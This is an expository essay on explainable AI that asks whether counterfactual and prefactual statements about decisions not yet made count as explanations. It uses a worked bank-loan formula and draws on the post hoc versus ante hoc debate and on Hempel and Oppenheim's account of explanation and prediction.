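# Do explanations of events that have not happened count as explainability in AI?

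## What is being asked, and what "after the fact" can mean

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. For example, when a bank's software turns down a loan or a hospital's software flags a scan, somebody wants to know why. Most XAI methods start from an output that the system has already given, and many are called "post hoc", Latin for "after this". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that nearly all analyses of causal explanation, not just those in AI, are retrospective. Yet people also ask about decisions that nobody has made yet, and about decisions that nobody will ever make. Researchers seldom ask outright whether the answers to such questions are explanations, though many imply a position in how they define their terms.

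### One loan model, four statements

Take an invented bank whose model doubles an applicant's yearly income, subtracts her debt and approves the loan if the result is high enough. With both amounts in units of 10,000 euros, the rule is:

approve if 2 × income − debt ≥ 6

An applicant earns 40,000 euros and owes 30,000. Her score is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, and the bank refuses her. The bank can then explain that her income added 8 points, her debt subtracted 3, and the total was one point too low. This is an after-the-event explanation, meaning that it is given after the outcome it explains.

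The bank can also give her a counterfactual by telling her that with an income of 45,000 euros and the same debt, she would have scored 6 and received the loan. Or it can give her a prefactual by telling her that the model will approve her next application if her income is then 45,000 euros and her debt is still 30,000. Her neighbour earns 50,000 euros, owes 50,000 and never applies for a loan. Had he applied, he would have scored 10 − 5 = 5, and the bank would have refused him for being one point short, as it did her.

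All four statements come from the same line of arithmetic, and nothing in it makes the first an explanation and the others something else. They differ in whether the event happened. The refusal happened, the approval in the counterfactual did not, and the approval in the prefactual may still happen. In the neighbour's case, there was no application to decide.

The form of the counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). An explanation of this form reports that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values. It then describes an alternative in which those variables have different values, all others stay constant, and the model returns a different score. Ideally the change is the smallest that alters the result, but which change is smallest depends on the measure.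 Our applicant would also have passed with 10,000 euros less debt, or with 2,500 euros more income and 5,000 less debt. The extra 5,000 euros of income is the smallest sum of the three but may be the hardest to obtain. Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe a measure, and they think several counterfactuals will often serve people better than one. The choice among them matters because, as *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Byrne, 2019) points out, not all counterfactuals help people understand equally well.

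The psychologists Epstude, Scholl and Roese (2016), in *Prefactual thoughts*, describe a prefactual thought as a belief that an action, if taken, will very probably bring about an outcome. Such thoughts often develop from counterfactuals and contribute to intentions. For example, the applicant might learn that earning 5,000 euros more would have been enough, conclude that it will be enough next time, and ask her employer for a rise. In XAI, *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022) defines counterfactual explanations as those that tell how an outcome could have been different in the past, and prefactual explanations as those that tell how it could be different in the future. Moving from the first kind to the second changes the tense and also adds the assumptions that the bank will keep its rule and that earning more will not itself alter her debt. The second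 assumption is about cause and effect, which the formula does not cover.

### After what?

"After the fact" can refer to different points in the history of a loan decision. Suppose a bank trains its model in January and uses it in March to score an application. The score is about whether the applicant would repay over the following ten years. An explanation can come after the training, after the output, or after the event that the output is about.

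The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines post hoc methods as those that people apply after training a model. "Post hoc" in this sense describes the technique and doesn't specify when the event being explained happens. The counterpart to a post hoc method is an inherently interpretable model, whose workings people can follow, as they can with the bank's formula.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) draws the dividing line later, with post hoc explanations coming after the model has made a decision. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines the terms formally by timing. If t_E is the time of the explanation and t_X is the time of the thing it explains, the explanation is post hoc when t_E > t_X and "ante hoc" when t_E < t_X. (Other authors reserve "ante hoc" for inherently interpretable models, and *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc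 Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) finds the term ambiguous even in that use.) In one of Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger's examples, a traffic management system notifies a passenger in an autonomous vehicle that roadworks have made another route faster, before the car changes course.

The senses of "after the fact" are easy to confuse. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017) defines "post hoc" as occurring after the event in question, but its leading example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a technique that approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a simpler model. LIME can be used on a trained model without any event having occurred.

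The event in the world may come well after the output. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) considers the explanation that a doctor receives before making a diagnosis, and the one that a police officer receives with an alert about possible terrorist activity. In both cases, the explanation comes after the software has produced its output but before the doctor or officer has decided what to do. The paper therefore calls it "ex ante", the lawyers' term for before a decision. The attack that the alert warns of may never take place. Similarly, the refused borrower can neither repay nor default, because the bank did not lend, so the event her score was about will never occur. Nobody would hesitate to call the account of her refusal an explanation. XAI already explains forecasts of events that do not happen, but explaining decisions that the model has not been in a position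 to make is contentious.

A post hoc method can produce an explanation before the event, because the method and the event can have different dates. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that nobody can read, and uses LIME to explain the results. If the applicant plans to apply next year with an income of 45,000 euros, the bank can enter her planned figures today and report which of them weighs most in the result. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes post hoc explainability as relying on techniques that explain decisions "for any given input", and a planned application is an input like any other. The explanation does come after an output, that of the trial run, but the trial run doesn't commit the bank to anything, and the decision she cares about is still a year away.

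The reverse combination is just as common. In April, a clerk can use the readable formula to explain the refusal in March. The model is inherently interpretable, but the explanation still comes after the event. Counterfactuals can also have the weaknesses of post hoc methods even when they describe the future. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most tools for generating counterfactuals are post hoc, and warns that such tools cannot accurately capture how a model decides because they operate independently of it. A tool that misrepresents the network will mislead the applicant about future decisions as well as past ones.

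According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), an explanation given before an automated decision can address only the mechanism, while one given afterwards can also address the reasons for the specific decision. This seems right for a bank that knows nothing about its future applicants, since it can publish the formula and little else. It is less convincing once an applicant has her figures ready, because the bank can then show her how her own numbers will combine. This prefactual explanation is specific to her, even though no decision has been made.

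### The thing explained, and the contrast

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Leue and colleagues allow it to be a whole system or one aspect of it, such as its behaviour or its decision procedure. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviews research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, concentrating on everyday explanations of why particular facts occurred. He reports a definition of the explanandum as whatever a why-question presupposes. "Why did the bank refuse me?" presupposes that the bank refused, so before March the applicant could not properly ask it. She would have to ask why the bank would refuse her. All four statements concern something that already exists if the explanandum is the bank's rule, but if it is a single decision, there is none to explain in the neighbour's case.

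Explainability is the capacity of a system to be explained to a given audience, but authors disagree about what that requires. For Leue and colleagues, there must be some means of producing an explanation for a target group, in a context and with a goal. A separate program attached to a neural network can be that means. Miller equates explainability with interpretability, which he defines as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Leue and colleagues' definition easily covers future decisions, but they also propose a stricter notion of explanation, in which the information must be provably correct and measurably contribute to understanding. A statement of what today's model does with next year's figures could meet that standard now, but a promise about next year's loan would be unlikely to meet it unless the bank could vouch for next year's model.

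The first major finding in Miller's review is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. P, the event that occurred, is the "fact", and Q, the one that did not, is the "foil". Our applicant presumably wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her. The answer depends on the foil. If she asks why the bank refused her but lent to a colleague who also owes 30,000 euros, the answer is the colleague's higher income. If she asks why it refused her now but would have lent to her two years ago, when she earned the same, the answer may be that her debt has grown. A foil also makes the question easier to answer, because the answer need only cite what differs between the two cases. Miller also reports an opposing view, from Van Bouwel and Weber, that some why-questions ask only about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity.

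Miller distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual, though some authors call the foil a counterfactual. The foil is an alternative outcome, here the approval. The counterfactual, as theorists of causation use the word, is an alternative in which the cause is absent, here the case where her income is 45,000 euros instead of 40,000. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) corrects the same confusion by pointing out that a counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would produce the contrasting output, so it is one way to answer a contrastive question. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), the question is why an AI system denied Tom a loan rather than approving it, and the answer is that he would have been offered the loan if his salary had been at least £30,000.

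So every contrastive explanation involves an event that did not happen. This supports before-the-event explanation less than it may seem to, because the event that did not happen is always Q, and P still occurred. The applicant's question about next year has no P yet. Miller classes "what if" questions as "how" questions rather than "why" questions, because they require simulating a change, not undoing something that happened. But he accepts that explanations can answer questions other than why-questions.

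### What people want explanations for

Wachter and colleagues treat explanations as a way to help the person affected by a decision to act as well as to understand. They propose three aims: to understand why a particular decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what could change to get the desired result in future under the current model. Each of the four statements can be judged by these aims, whatever it is called.

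The plain account of the refusal is the most helpful for understanding the decision because it shows how the applicant's income and debt each contributed. If she hears only the counterfactual about income, she doesn't learn what part her debt played.

Contesting requires an existing decision and, usually, a suspected mistake. Suppose the applicant had already repaid 10,000 euros and the bank's records were out of date. She would learn from a counterfactual about debt that the bank refused her the loan because of this error. Wachter and colleagues similarly argue that counterfactuals show people which data mattered, so that nobody has to check everything the company holds. A faulty rule is harder to detect. If the bank set its threshold at 6 when its own evidence supported 5, every counterfactual would be true of the model without revealing the fault. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the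 Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) address this difficulty. They examine various ways in which algorithmic decisions fail and how far counterfactuals help people detect the underlying errors, and they propose modifications.

If the decision was accurate, there may be nothing to contest, and the aim is then to get a different decision next time. A prefactual is the natural form of explanation for this purpose, but it is also the most vulnerable to later changes in how the bank decides. If the bank raises its threshold to 7 before the applicant returns, her 45,000 euros of income will still give her a score of 6 and she will not get a loan, although the counterfactual about March will still be true. Wachter and colleagues therefore limit this use to models and settings that vary little over time, or to models that the company freezes for the person concerned. They also suggest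 that a company could bind itself by contract to honour the stated terms for a fixed period.

There are two main answers to the general question. One is that an explanation accounts for something that has happened, so a statement about a decision nobody has made is a forecast, advice or a description of the model, however useful it may be. The other is that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on. That dependence can hold before a decision is made, so a statement of it is an explanation whether or not the decision ever comes. Both views can count the counterfactual about March as an explanation, since the refusal took place. They disagree about whether statements about the applicant's next attempt and about the neighbour are explanations too.

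## How the literature uses "post hoc" and "ante hoc"

Most XAI researchers call an explanation "post hoc" if it comes from a separate technique and "ante hoc" if it comes from the model itself, but a few define the terms by when the explanation is given. The same explanation can therefore be post hoc in one usage and ante hoc in the other, which makes it hard to tell what critics of "post hoc" explanation are objecting to.

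### How "post hoc" got its meaning

An early source for the contrast is Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, Lipton distinguished interpretable models from post hoc explanations of models. One property he discussed under interpretability was simulatability, meaning that a person can work through the model's calculation by hand. (Researchers also use the word for how well an explanation lets people predict a model's outputs.) The bank's formula is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone can double an income and subtract a debt. His post hoc explanations included texts, visualisations, accounts of single outputs, and examples. None of these depends on when an event took place. A program can highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis, whether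 the X-ray is of yesterday's patient or is a test image that belongs to no patient.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin advised against relying on post hoc explanations of black boxes, which are models whose workings people cannot follow because the owner keeps them secret or because they are too complicated. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt report her complaint that nothing guarantees a post hoc explanation is true to the model. She preferred models whose form obeys constraints from their field of use. A bank might require, for example, that a higher income never lower an applicant's score. Since then, writers have often used "post hoc" as a criticism as well as a description, and Sokol and Vogt call post hoc explainability "less desirable".

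In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) base the distinction entirely on where the information comes from. (The 2019 review already describes a taxonomy of theirs, so the scheme is older than this paper.) If the explaining system has only the information available to any outside observer, they call the result a "post-hoc rationalisation". If the information comes from the process that made the decision and keeps its meaning, they call the explanation "introspective". Some cases fall in between, such as tools that examine the inside of a neural network without retracing the exact steps behind an output.

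They treat the scope of an explanation separately. A "justification" concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, while "teaching" covers everything else, including how much an attribute would have to change to alter the result. Teaching may use synthetic cases that the model itself generates. The scheme therefore covers the neighbour who never applies for a loan, and the bank's account of his case could be introspective or a post-hoc rationalisation. Teaching can concern the past or the future, so tense does not separate it from justification. Our applicant could ask how much more income she needed in March or how much she will need next year.

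More recent definitions still classify explanations by their source. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes post hoc explanation models as systems that reverse-engineer explanations of a black box from its earlier inputs and outputs. The data come from the past, but the explanation need not concern a past event. The paper's examples include partial dependence plots, which show how a model's output varies with an input across a whole dataset rather than describing a particular decision.

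*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the same usage with three functions. The function f is the real phenomenon, h* is the model's learned approximation of f, and p* is a simpler approximation of h* that people can understand. In lending, f relates an applicant's circumstances to whether she would repay, h* is the bank's neural network, and p* is the simple model that LIME fits to the network's behaviour. With an inherently interpretable model, people read h* directly and there is no p*. None of these definitions refers to time.

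### The meanings of "ante hoc"

Sokol and Vogt find that researchers generally use "post hoc" consistently but give "ante hoc" several meanings. Some apply "ante hoc" to transparent models that explain themselves, and others to inherently interpretable systems. It can also mean that one model produces both the prediction and the explanation, or that the model, or part of it, is the explanation. Another meaning, which Sokol and Vogt call the functional definition, comes from Rudin's constraints.

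The bank's formula satisfies all of these, but other models satisfy only some. A single neural network can produce both a loan decision and a sentence of reasons, though nobody can understand the network by reading it. A simple linear formula is transparent in form, but if its inputs are numerical codes that another program has extracted from the applicant's data, she won't learn much from reading it. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow with five questions but practically impossible to follow with ten thousand.

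If the tree is large, people may need a second program to make sense of it, even though the model is transparent. Suppose one branch of the bank's tree ends in approval if income is at least 45,000 euros and in refusal if it is lower. A program can compare these two neighbouring end points and report that our applicant would have received the loan with 5,000 euros more income. The program is separate from the tree and runs after training, so by one test its output is post hoc. Yet everything in the output comes from the tree, and Sokol and Vogt regard explanations of this sort as guaranteed to be truthful. They conclude that whether an explanation is ante hoc or post hoc depends on where its information comes from, not on how that information is extracted. On this view, the program's report is as reliable for an application that nobody has made as for one that the bank has already refused.

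Sokol and Vogt's finding about usage is an expert judgement in a position paper, which does not count how often each meaning occurs. A page later, they qualify it by writing that researchers use both labels inconsistently. The definitions in the previous section support this qualification, since they place "post hoc" variously after training, after the decision and after the event. For "post hoc", researchers mostly share the idea of a separate technique working on a finished model. None of the meanings of "ante hoc" on Sokol and Vogt's list requires the explanation to precede the event.

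### A definition by the clock

Leue and colleagues introduce that requirement. In their notation, an explanation E is information that helps a representative R of a target group G understand an explanandum X, in a context C and with a goal θ. They separate the system that explains, S_E, from the system it explains, S_X, and give each its own context, C_E and C_X.

Their example is a smart coffee machine. Bob tries several times to order a coffee, then gives up. Later an app tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself. The failed order belongs to C_X and occurs at t_X, while the notification belongs to C_E and occurs at t_E. Since t_E > t_X, the explanation is post hoc. If the coffee machine had sent the message itself, S_E and S_X would be the same system, which the paper calls self-explainable. The explanation would still be post hoc because it would come after the failed order.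 Whether a system explains itself is therefore a separate question from when it does so. The labels "post hoc" and "ante hoc" concern only timing here, unlike Sheh and Monteath's labels, which concern only the source.

The bank's explanation tool can again run LIME on figures that our applicant plans to submit to its neural network, this time in October for a decision next March. Here R is the applicant, G is the group of people seeking loans, and θ is to help her get one. S_X is the network, S_E is the tool, and X is the decision in March. The explanation comes in October, so t_E < t_X and it is ante hoc. For anyone who follows the usual definition, it is post hoc, because LIME builds a second model to account for the first. The labels agree in some cases and conflict in others:

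| What the bank explains | Label by source | Label by timing |
|---|---|---|
| A past refusal, from the readable formula | Ante hoc | Post hoc |
| A planned application, from the readable formula | Ante hoc | Ante hoc |
| A past refusal by the neural network, using LIME | Post hoc | Post hoc |
| A planned application to the neural network, using LIME | Post hoc | Ante hoc |

The timing label also depends on what we take X to be, so the same message to the same applicant can receive any of the three labels. If X is the output of October's trial run, the explanation follows it and is post hoc. If X is the way the network weighs income against debt, it has no single date. Leue and colleagues allow this kind of explanandum, but their timing label depends on whether the explanation comes before, during or after X "happened". The best fit is "during", or t_E = t_X, because the network is in use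 the whole time.

The definition covers events that have not happened yet, but not events that never happen, such as the decision on the neighbour's application. Because that decision never occurs, t_X has no value, and the explanation is neither before, during nor after it. The paper's own example, in which a car tells its passenger, Alice, about roadworks before changing its route, has a similar problem. If Alice had told the car to keep to its usual route, the message would have explained a change that never took place. Using the expected time of the event could repair the definition, at least where somebody expects the event.

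The definition is a proposal based on a comparison of earlier definitions and tried on two traffic scenarios. It is therefore not evidence that usage has changed. Its purpose also differs from Rudin's. Leue and colleagues want systems that can choose a good moment to explain, and in their scenario the traffic system contacts Alice early to save time and avoid overloading her. They cover the correctness of explanations in a separate requirement.

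### Why most analyses look back

Even if "post hoc" seldom refers to the date of an event, researchers may still be mostly interested in the past. Mueller and colleagues find that nearly all analyses of causal explanation are retrospective, though this finding comes from a passage about planning. There, they also observe that explanation often helps people imagine possible futures, and they distinguish counterfactual reasoning about the past from prospective reasoning about what might happen in the future. Prospective reasoning has to allow for causes that continue after their first effects appear. For example, our applicant's debt contributed to her refusal in March and may still be there when she applies again.

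Under this division, a counterfactual about the March refusal is retrospective even though the approval it describes never happened. The reviewers count planning as prospective reasoning and cite several studies on explaining plans, so the exceptions to their finding are not negligible.

They give no count to support the finding, and they call their review selective. They also focused on cases where an AI system reaches a conclusion that somebody then has to explain, which favours work on the past. Some of the studies they describe do concern the future. Dodge and colleagues (2018) examined how 16 broadcasters commented on matches of the computer game StarCraft. The broadcasters explained why things had or had not happened, but also what might happen next. Muramatsu and Pratt (2001) asked people to predict the results of web searches and then explain their predictions. The finding is good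 evidence of what researchers have tended to analyse, but much weaker evidence of what can be an explanation, a question that depends on arguments from the theory of explanation.

The word "counterfactual" can also refer to the future. Elsewhere in their review, Mueller and colleagues describe "What would happen if?" as a counterfactual question. *Explanation Ontology* (2020), a classification of explanation types for AI, uses the same words to introduce the question that a counterfactual explanation answers. The applicant could ask that question about an application she has already made or one she is still considering. A reader who assumes that all "counterfactual explanations" in XAI are about past decisions will miss some of the work on future ones.

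### The case against post hoc explanations

The dispute over post hoc methods is mainly about whether their explanations are accurate. Hatherley and colleagues quote Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the model itself. In Oh's notation, if p* matches h* for every applicant, the bank could replace its network with p*. Otherwise, p* misdescribes how the bank treats at least one applicant.

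This is persuasive about explanations that stand in for a whole model, but less so about explanations that make a single claim. If the bank enters an income of 45,000 euros and a debt of 30,000 into its network and the network approves the loan, then the counterfactual that those figures would have led to approval is true, although it contains far less than the network does. Sokol and Vogt accept that counterfactuals from a separate program can be truthful about a model's behaviour while giving only a partial view of it. The counterfactual leaves out how the network arrived at its answer, which an explanation must include to be faithful in the sense of reflecting what produced the output.

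Rudin makes a related complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. In her view, they show nothing about what the model did with those parts. A doctor can see that a shadow on the lung influenced the model without learning how the model interpreted it. Sheh and Monteath similarly distinguish explanations that identify the attributes a system used from those that show how it used them.

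Other critics doubt that post hoc explanations provide understanding at all. Hatherley and colleagues report that Babic and co-authors called them "fool's gold" in 2021 because they offer rationalisations that merely satisfy the user. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also record the criticism that post hoc explanation algorithms provide only "after the fact rationalizations". Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) support this doubt, since some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An untrained model has learned nothing from data, so an explanation that looks equally sensible for it cannot reflect what a model has learned.

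Oh defends post hoc methods but lists mathematical results that support the same conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that popular feature attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the responsibility for an output, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Other researchers have shown that it is computationally intractable to find explanations that are both simple and faithful for most models that are at all complex. These results concern what can go wrong in general, and Oh notes that Bilodeau and colleagues obtained better results with methods designed for a specific task.

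Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection, that knowing how a model reached an output does not show that the output is correct. This is true, but it applies equally to the bank's readable formula, which the clerk can explain perfectly even if it predicts repayment poorly.

### The replies

*AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, defends post hoc methods against the bad associations of their name. It suggests that "post hoc" alarms people because it recalls *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first, and "post hoc rationalisation", the invention of an acceptable reason to hide the real one. It argues that a similarity of names is no evidence about the quality of the methods.

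The answer deals with the fallacy. Someone who knew only that our applicant moved house in February and was refused in March would commit the fallacy by blaming the move. A post hoc method can test that explanation by changing only the address and checking whether the network still refuses her. In any case, none of the critics above accuses XAI researchers of this mistake.

The answer is weaker against the charge of rationalisation, because the critics did not base that charge on the name. They think an explanation built without access to the model's reasoning may, like an invented excuse, cite reasons that had no effect. Oh accepts the resemblance, comparing post hoc explanations to the accounts that human experts give of judgements they cannot fully introspect. Hatherley and colleagues add that people rely on such experts anyway, which shows that we tolerate imperfect explanations from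 people but not that the explanations are true. Oh also offers a better defence, that researchers can examine the inside of an AI system much more thoroughly than a human mind, but this helps only those who carry out the examination.

The more substantial reply is that simplified accounts can be true. In the Cardiff University essay's example, a driver who explains that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch is right, even though he leaves out nearly all the physics. Similarly, the ideal gas law explains how gases behave in many conditions, although it ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The essay's test is whether an explanation identifies the right point of intervention, meaning the change to the input that would have changed the result, so leaving out a detail is harmless unless it leads to the wrong intervention.

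This refutes the claim that every simplification is false, but it doesn't show how to tell a harmless omission from a harmful one. Suppose the bank's network follows the familiar formula, except that it ignores any income above 44,000 euros. A simple model that imitates the network for incomes between 38,000 and 42,000 euros would reproduce the formula but miss the limit. It would correctly explain that our applicant, with 40,000 euros of income and 30,000 of debt, was one point short, but wrongly imply that an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough. The network would count only 44,000 of that, so her score would be 8.8 − 3 = 5.8. No pay rise would get her the loan unless she also paid off 2,000 euros of debt.

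A trial run with 45,000 euros would expose the error, but with hundreds of inputs the bank could not try every combination. Sheh and Monteath point out that in general nobody can know where or by how much a post-hoc rationalisation differs from the system without probing. By contrast, physicists know a good deal about the conditions in which the ideal gas law fails. The essay concedes that the reliability of post hoc methods is a reasonable worry and leaves it to research.

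Oh develops the reply further as "bounded factivity". Factivity is the requirement that everything in an explanation be true, and the bounded requirement is truth within limits that the explainer openly states. His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue and used several explanation methods to see what the models relied on. The best model relied more on two less studied cell types and on nerve structures than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually emphasise. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes.

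The study is a good argument for post hoc methods in science, where an explanation can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test on the tissue itself. The hypothesis might be correct even if the explanation misrepresented the model. In Oh's notation, the researchers want to learn about f, and h* is only a means to that. Our applicant instead wants to know about h*, the model that refused her. Oh also argues that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post hoc explanation simplifies a model, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. The comparison fails for a loan decision because the bank's formula, though it may be wrong about who repays, is exactly what the bank used to decide.

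Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations largely by their usefulness. They cite Senoner and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when highlighted images accompanied the model's output than without them. The radiologists became better at following the model when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. However, Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes increased people's uncritical reliance on automated advice, and Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that teams could perform worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues accept that more research is needed to establish when explanations help. Even the favourable results would not satisfy Rudin, because an explanation can improve decisions without describing how the model works.

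One of their examples concerns the truth of explanations as well as their usefulness. Wang and Yin (2021) found that post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Hatherley and colleagues infer that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system. This inference seems reasonable for the cases where the predictions succeed. The applicant who relied on the simplified formula would also have predicted the network's decisions correctly for incomes up to 44,000 euros.

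### Faithfulness or timing?

We can separate the two issues by changing only the date of a decision. Suppose the network refused our applicant in March and LIME reports that her debt weighed most. Rudin would object that LIME's simple model may not match the network. The same objection applies if the applicant has not applied yet and the bank runs LIME on the figures she intends to submit. But it doesn't apply when the clerk explains the March refusal from the readable formula, even though the date is the same. The findings about untrained models and random guessing also concern the methods, whatever the date of the decision.

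Whether an explanation is a rationalisation does not depend on when it is given. The term usually refers to reasons that somebody produces after a decision, which are suspect because they may have played no part in it. The clerk's explanation also comes afterwards, but it is not a rationalisation, because the formula was already in use in March. A bank could also prepare a misleading list of reasons before it refused anybody.

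Like the critics' arguments, the defenders' are not limited to past events. The Cardiff University essay describes post hoc techniques as used after a decision to predict how it could have gone differently. But it says they are valuable partly because they show a rejected job applicant how to do better next time. It also says that engineers using Newtonian physics can explain why a bridge will collapse under more than a certain load. The essay treats this as an ordinary explanation, though the collapse has not happened and may never happen.

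Timing affects how easily people can check an explanation and how much they stand to lose if it is wrong. After a refusal, the bank can compare the explanation with a decision it has made. Before an application, it has only trial runs to compare it with, and the network may change before the person applies. Sheh and Monteath warn that post-hoc rationalisations have limited power to predict decisions beyond the cases seen in operation or training, and an applicant who is planning ahead may well fall outside those cases. The interpretable models that Rudin recommends have an advantage because their owners can publish the rule before anyone applies. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (2024), the companion to the essay on post hoc methods, gives the example of college admissions, where future applicants who know that mathematics grades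 and community service count can start working on both before there is any decision to explain.

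## Must the explained event have happened?

If the bank replaced its neural network with the old readable formula, the doubts about accuracy would disappear, but a critic could still deny that the bank can explain a decision it has not made. Philosophers of science have argued about a closely related question since the 1940s: how explaining an event differs from predicting it. Their examples are thermometers, shadows and diseases rather than automated decisions, so applying their definitions to a loan takes some interpretation.

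### One form for explanation and prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions in which it happened. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, but soon the mercury warms too and expands more than the glass. The conditions include the glass tube and the hot water, and the laws concern heat and expansion. Anyone who knew all the conditions and laws could deduce the drop and the rise.

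In general form, the premises C₁, …, Cₖ state the conditions and L₁, …, Lᵣ state the laws, while the conclusion E describes the event. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. E must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must need the laws, the premises must be open to test by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning that it involves laws. For our applicant's refusal, the argument is:

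- L: the bank approves an application if 2 × income − debt ≥ 6, and otherwise refuses it
- C: the applicant applies with an income of 4 and a debt of 3
- E: the bank refuses her application

Strictly speaking, the bank's rule is not a law, because in the formal part of their paper Hempel and Oppenheim do not allow a fundamental law to refer to any particular thing, such as a bank. But they also apply their model to a 1946 crash in American cotton prices, where nobody could state the regularities in the speculators' behaviour exactly, and they accept the result as an incomplete explanation. The bank's rule can likewise stand in for a law, and it is much more exact than anything that could be said about the speculators.

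Hempel and Oppenheim then claim that a scientific prediction has the same form as an explanation, a claim later writers called the symmetry thesis. We call the argument an explanation if somebody supplies the premises after we know that E has occurred, and a prediction if somebody derives E before it occurs. The difference is "of a pragmatic character", meaning that it lies in people's situation and not in the argument. Hempel and Oppenheim also use prediction as a test of explanation. By this test, it is incomplete to say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

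In this vocabulary, a bank that tells the applicant in October how it will decide in March is making a prediction, but it gives her the same rule and the same kind of deduction as it would after a refusal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)* says that explanation and prediction differ pragmatically in their purpose, since an explanation takes its conclusion as true, while a prediction is meant to make a convincing case for it. Our applicant already knows that the bank refused her, but she may well need convincing that 45,000 euros will be enough next time, and for that she has to trust the premises as well as follow the arithmetic.

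### Flagpoles, barometers and a rare disease

In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate that followed, Salmon reports that Hempel later divided the symmetry thesis into two claims: every explanation could have served as a prediction, and every prediction could serve as an explanation. The best-known counterexamples are to the second claim.

In Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan α when the sun is at an angle α above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, we can deduce from the height of a ten-metre pole that its shadow is ten metres long, and this explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, a study of explanation for AI, write out both arguments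 and conclude that predictive power is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. Similarly, the bank can use the loan formula to deduce from a score of 5 and a debt of 3 that the applicant's income is (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, or 40,000 euros, but her score is not the reason she earns that amount.

A sharp fall in the barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but does not explain it, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Similarly, suppose a second bank uses the same formula and refuses our applicant in February. Anyone who knows this can predict the refusal in March without being able to explain it. In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis describes both kinds of mistake. What looks like a cause of an event may be one of its effects, as with the shadow, or a side effect of one of its causes, as with the barometer.

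The shadow fails to explain the pole because it does not cause it, not because of when either occurs, so these cases do not show that explanation must look back. If we know the height of the pole and where the sun will be at noon tomorrow, we can work out today how long the shadow will be and why. Salmon also describes an astronomer who deduces that a lunar eclipse took place from the positions of the earth, sun and moon after it. Hardly anyone would call this an explanation, although the eclipse has happened and every premise is true. So a deduction about an event does not explain it just because the event has happened. Hempel considered requiring the conditions to come before the event, but decided against it.

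The counterexamples to the first claim, that every explanation could have been a prediction, are more damaging to the idea that an event can be explained before it happens. Michael Scriven's example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only if the earlier stages go untreated. Untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the infection beforehand should have predicted that this patient would not. Kitcher recalls the usual version, about a mayor, as the standard case of explaining something very unlikely. Scriven also argued that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without predicting what will evolve.

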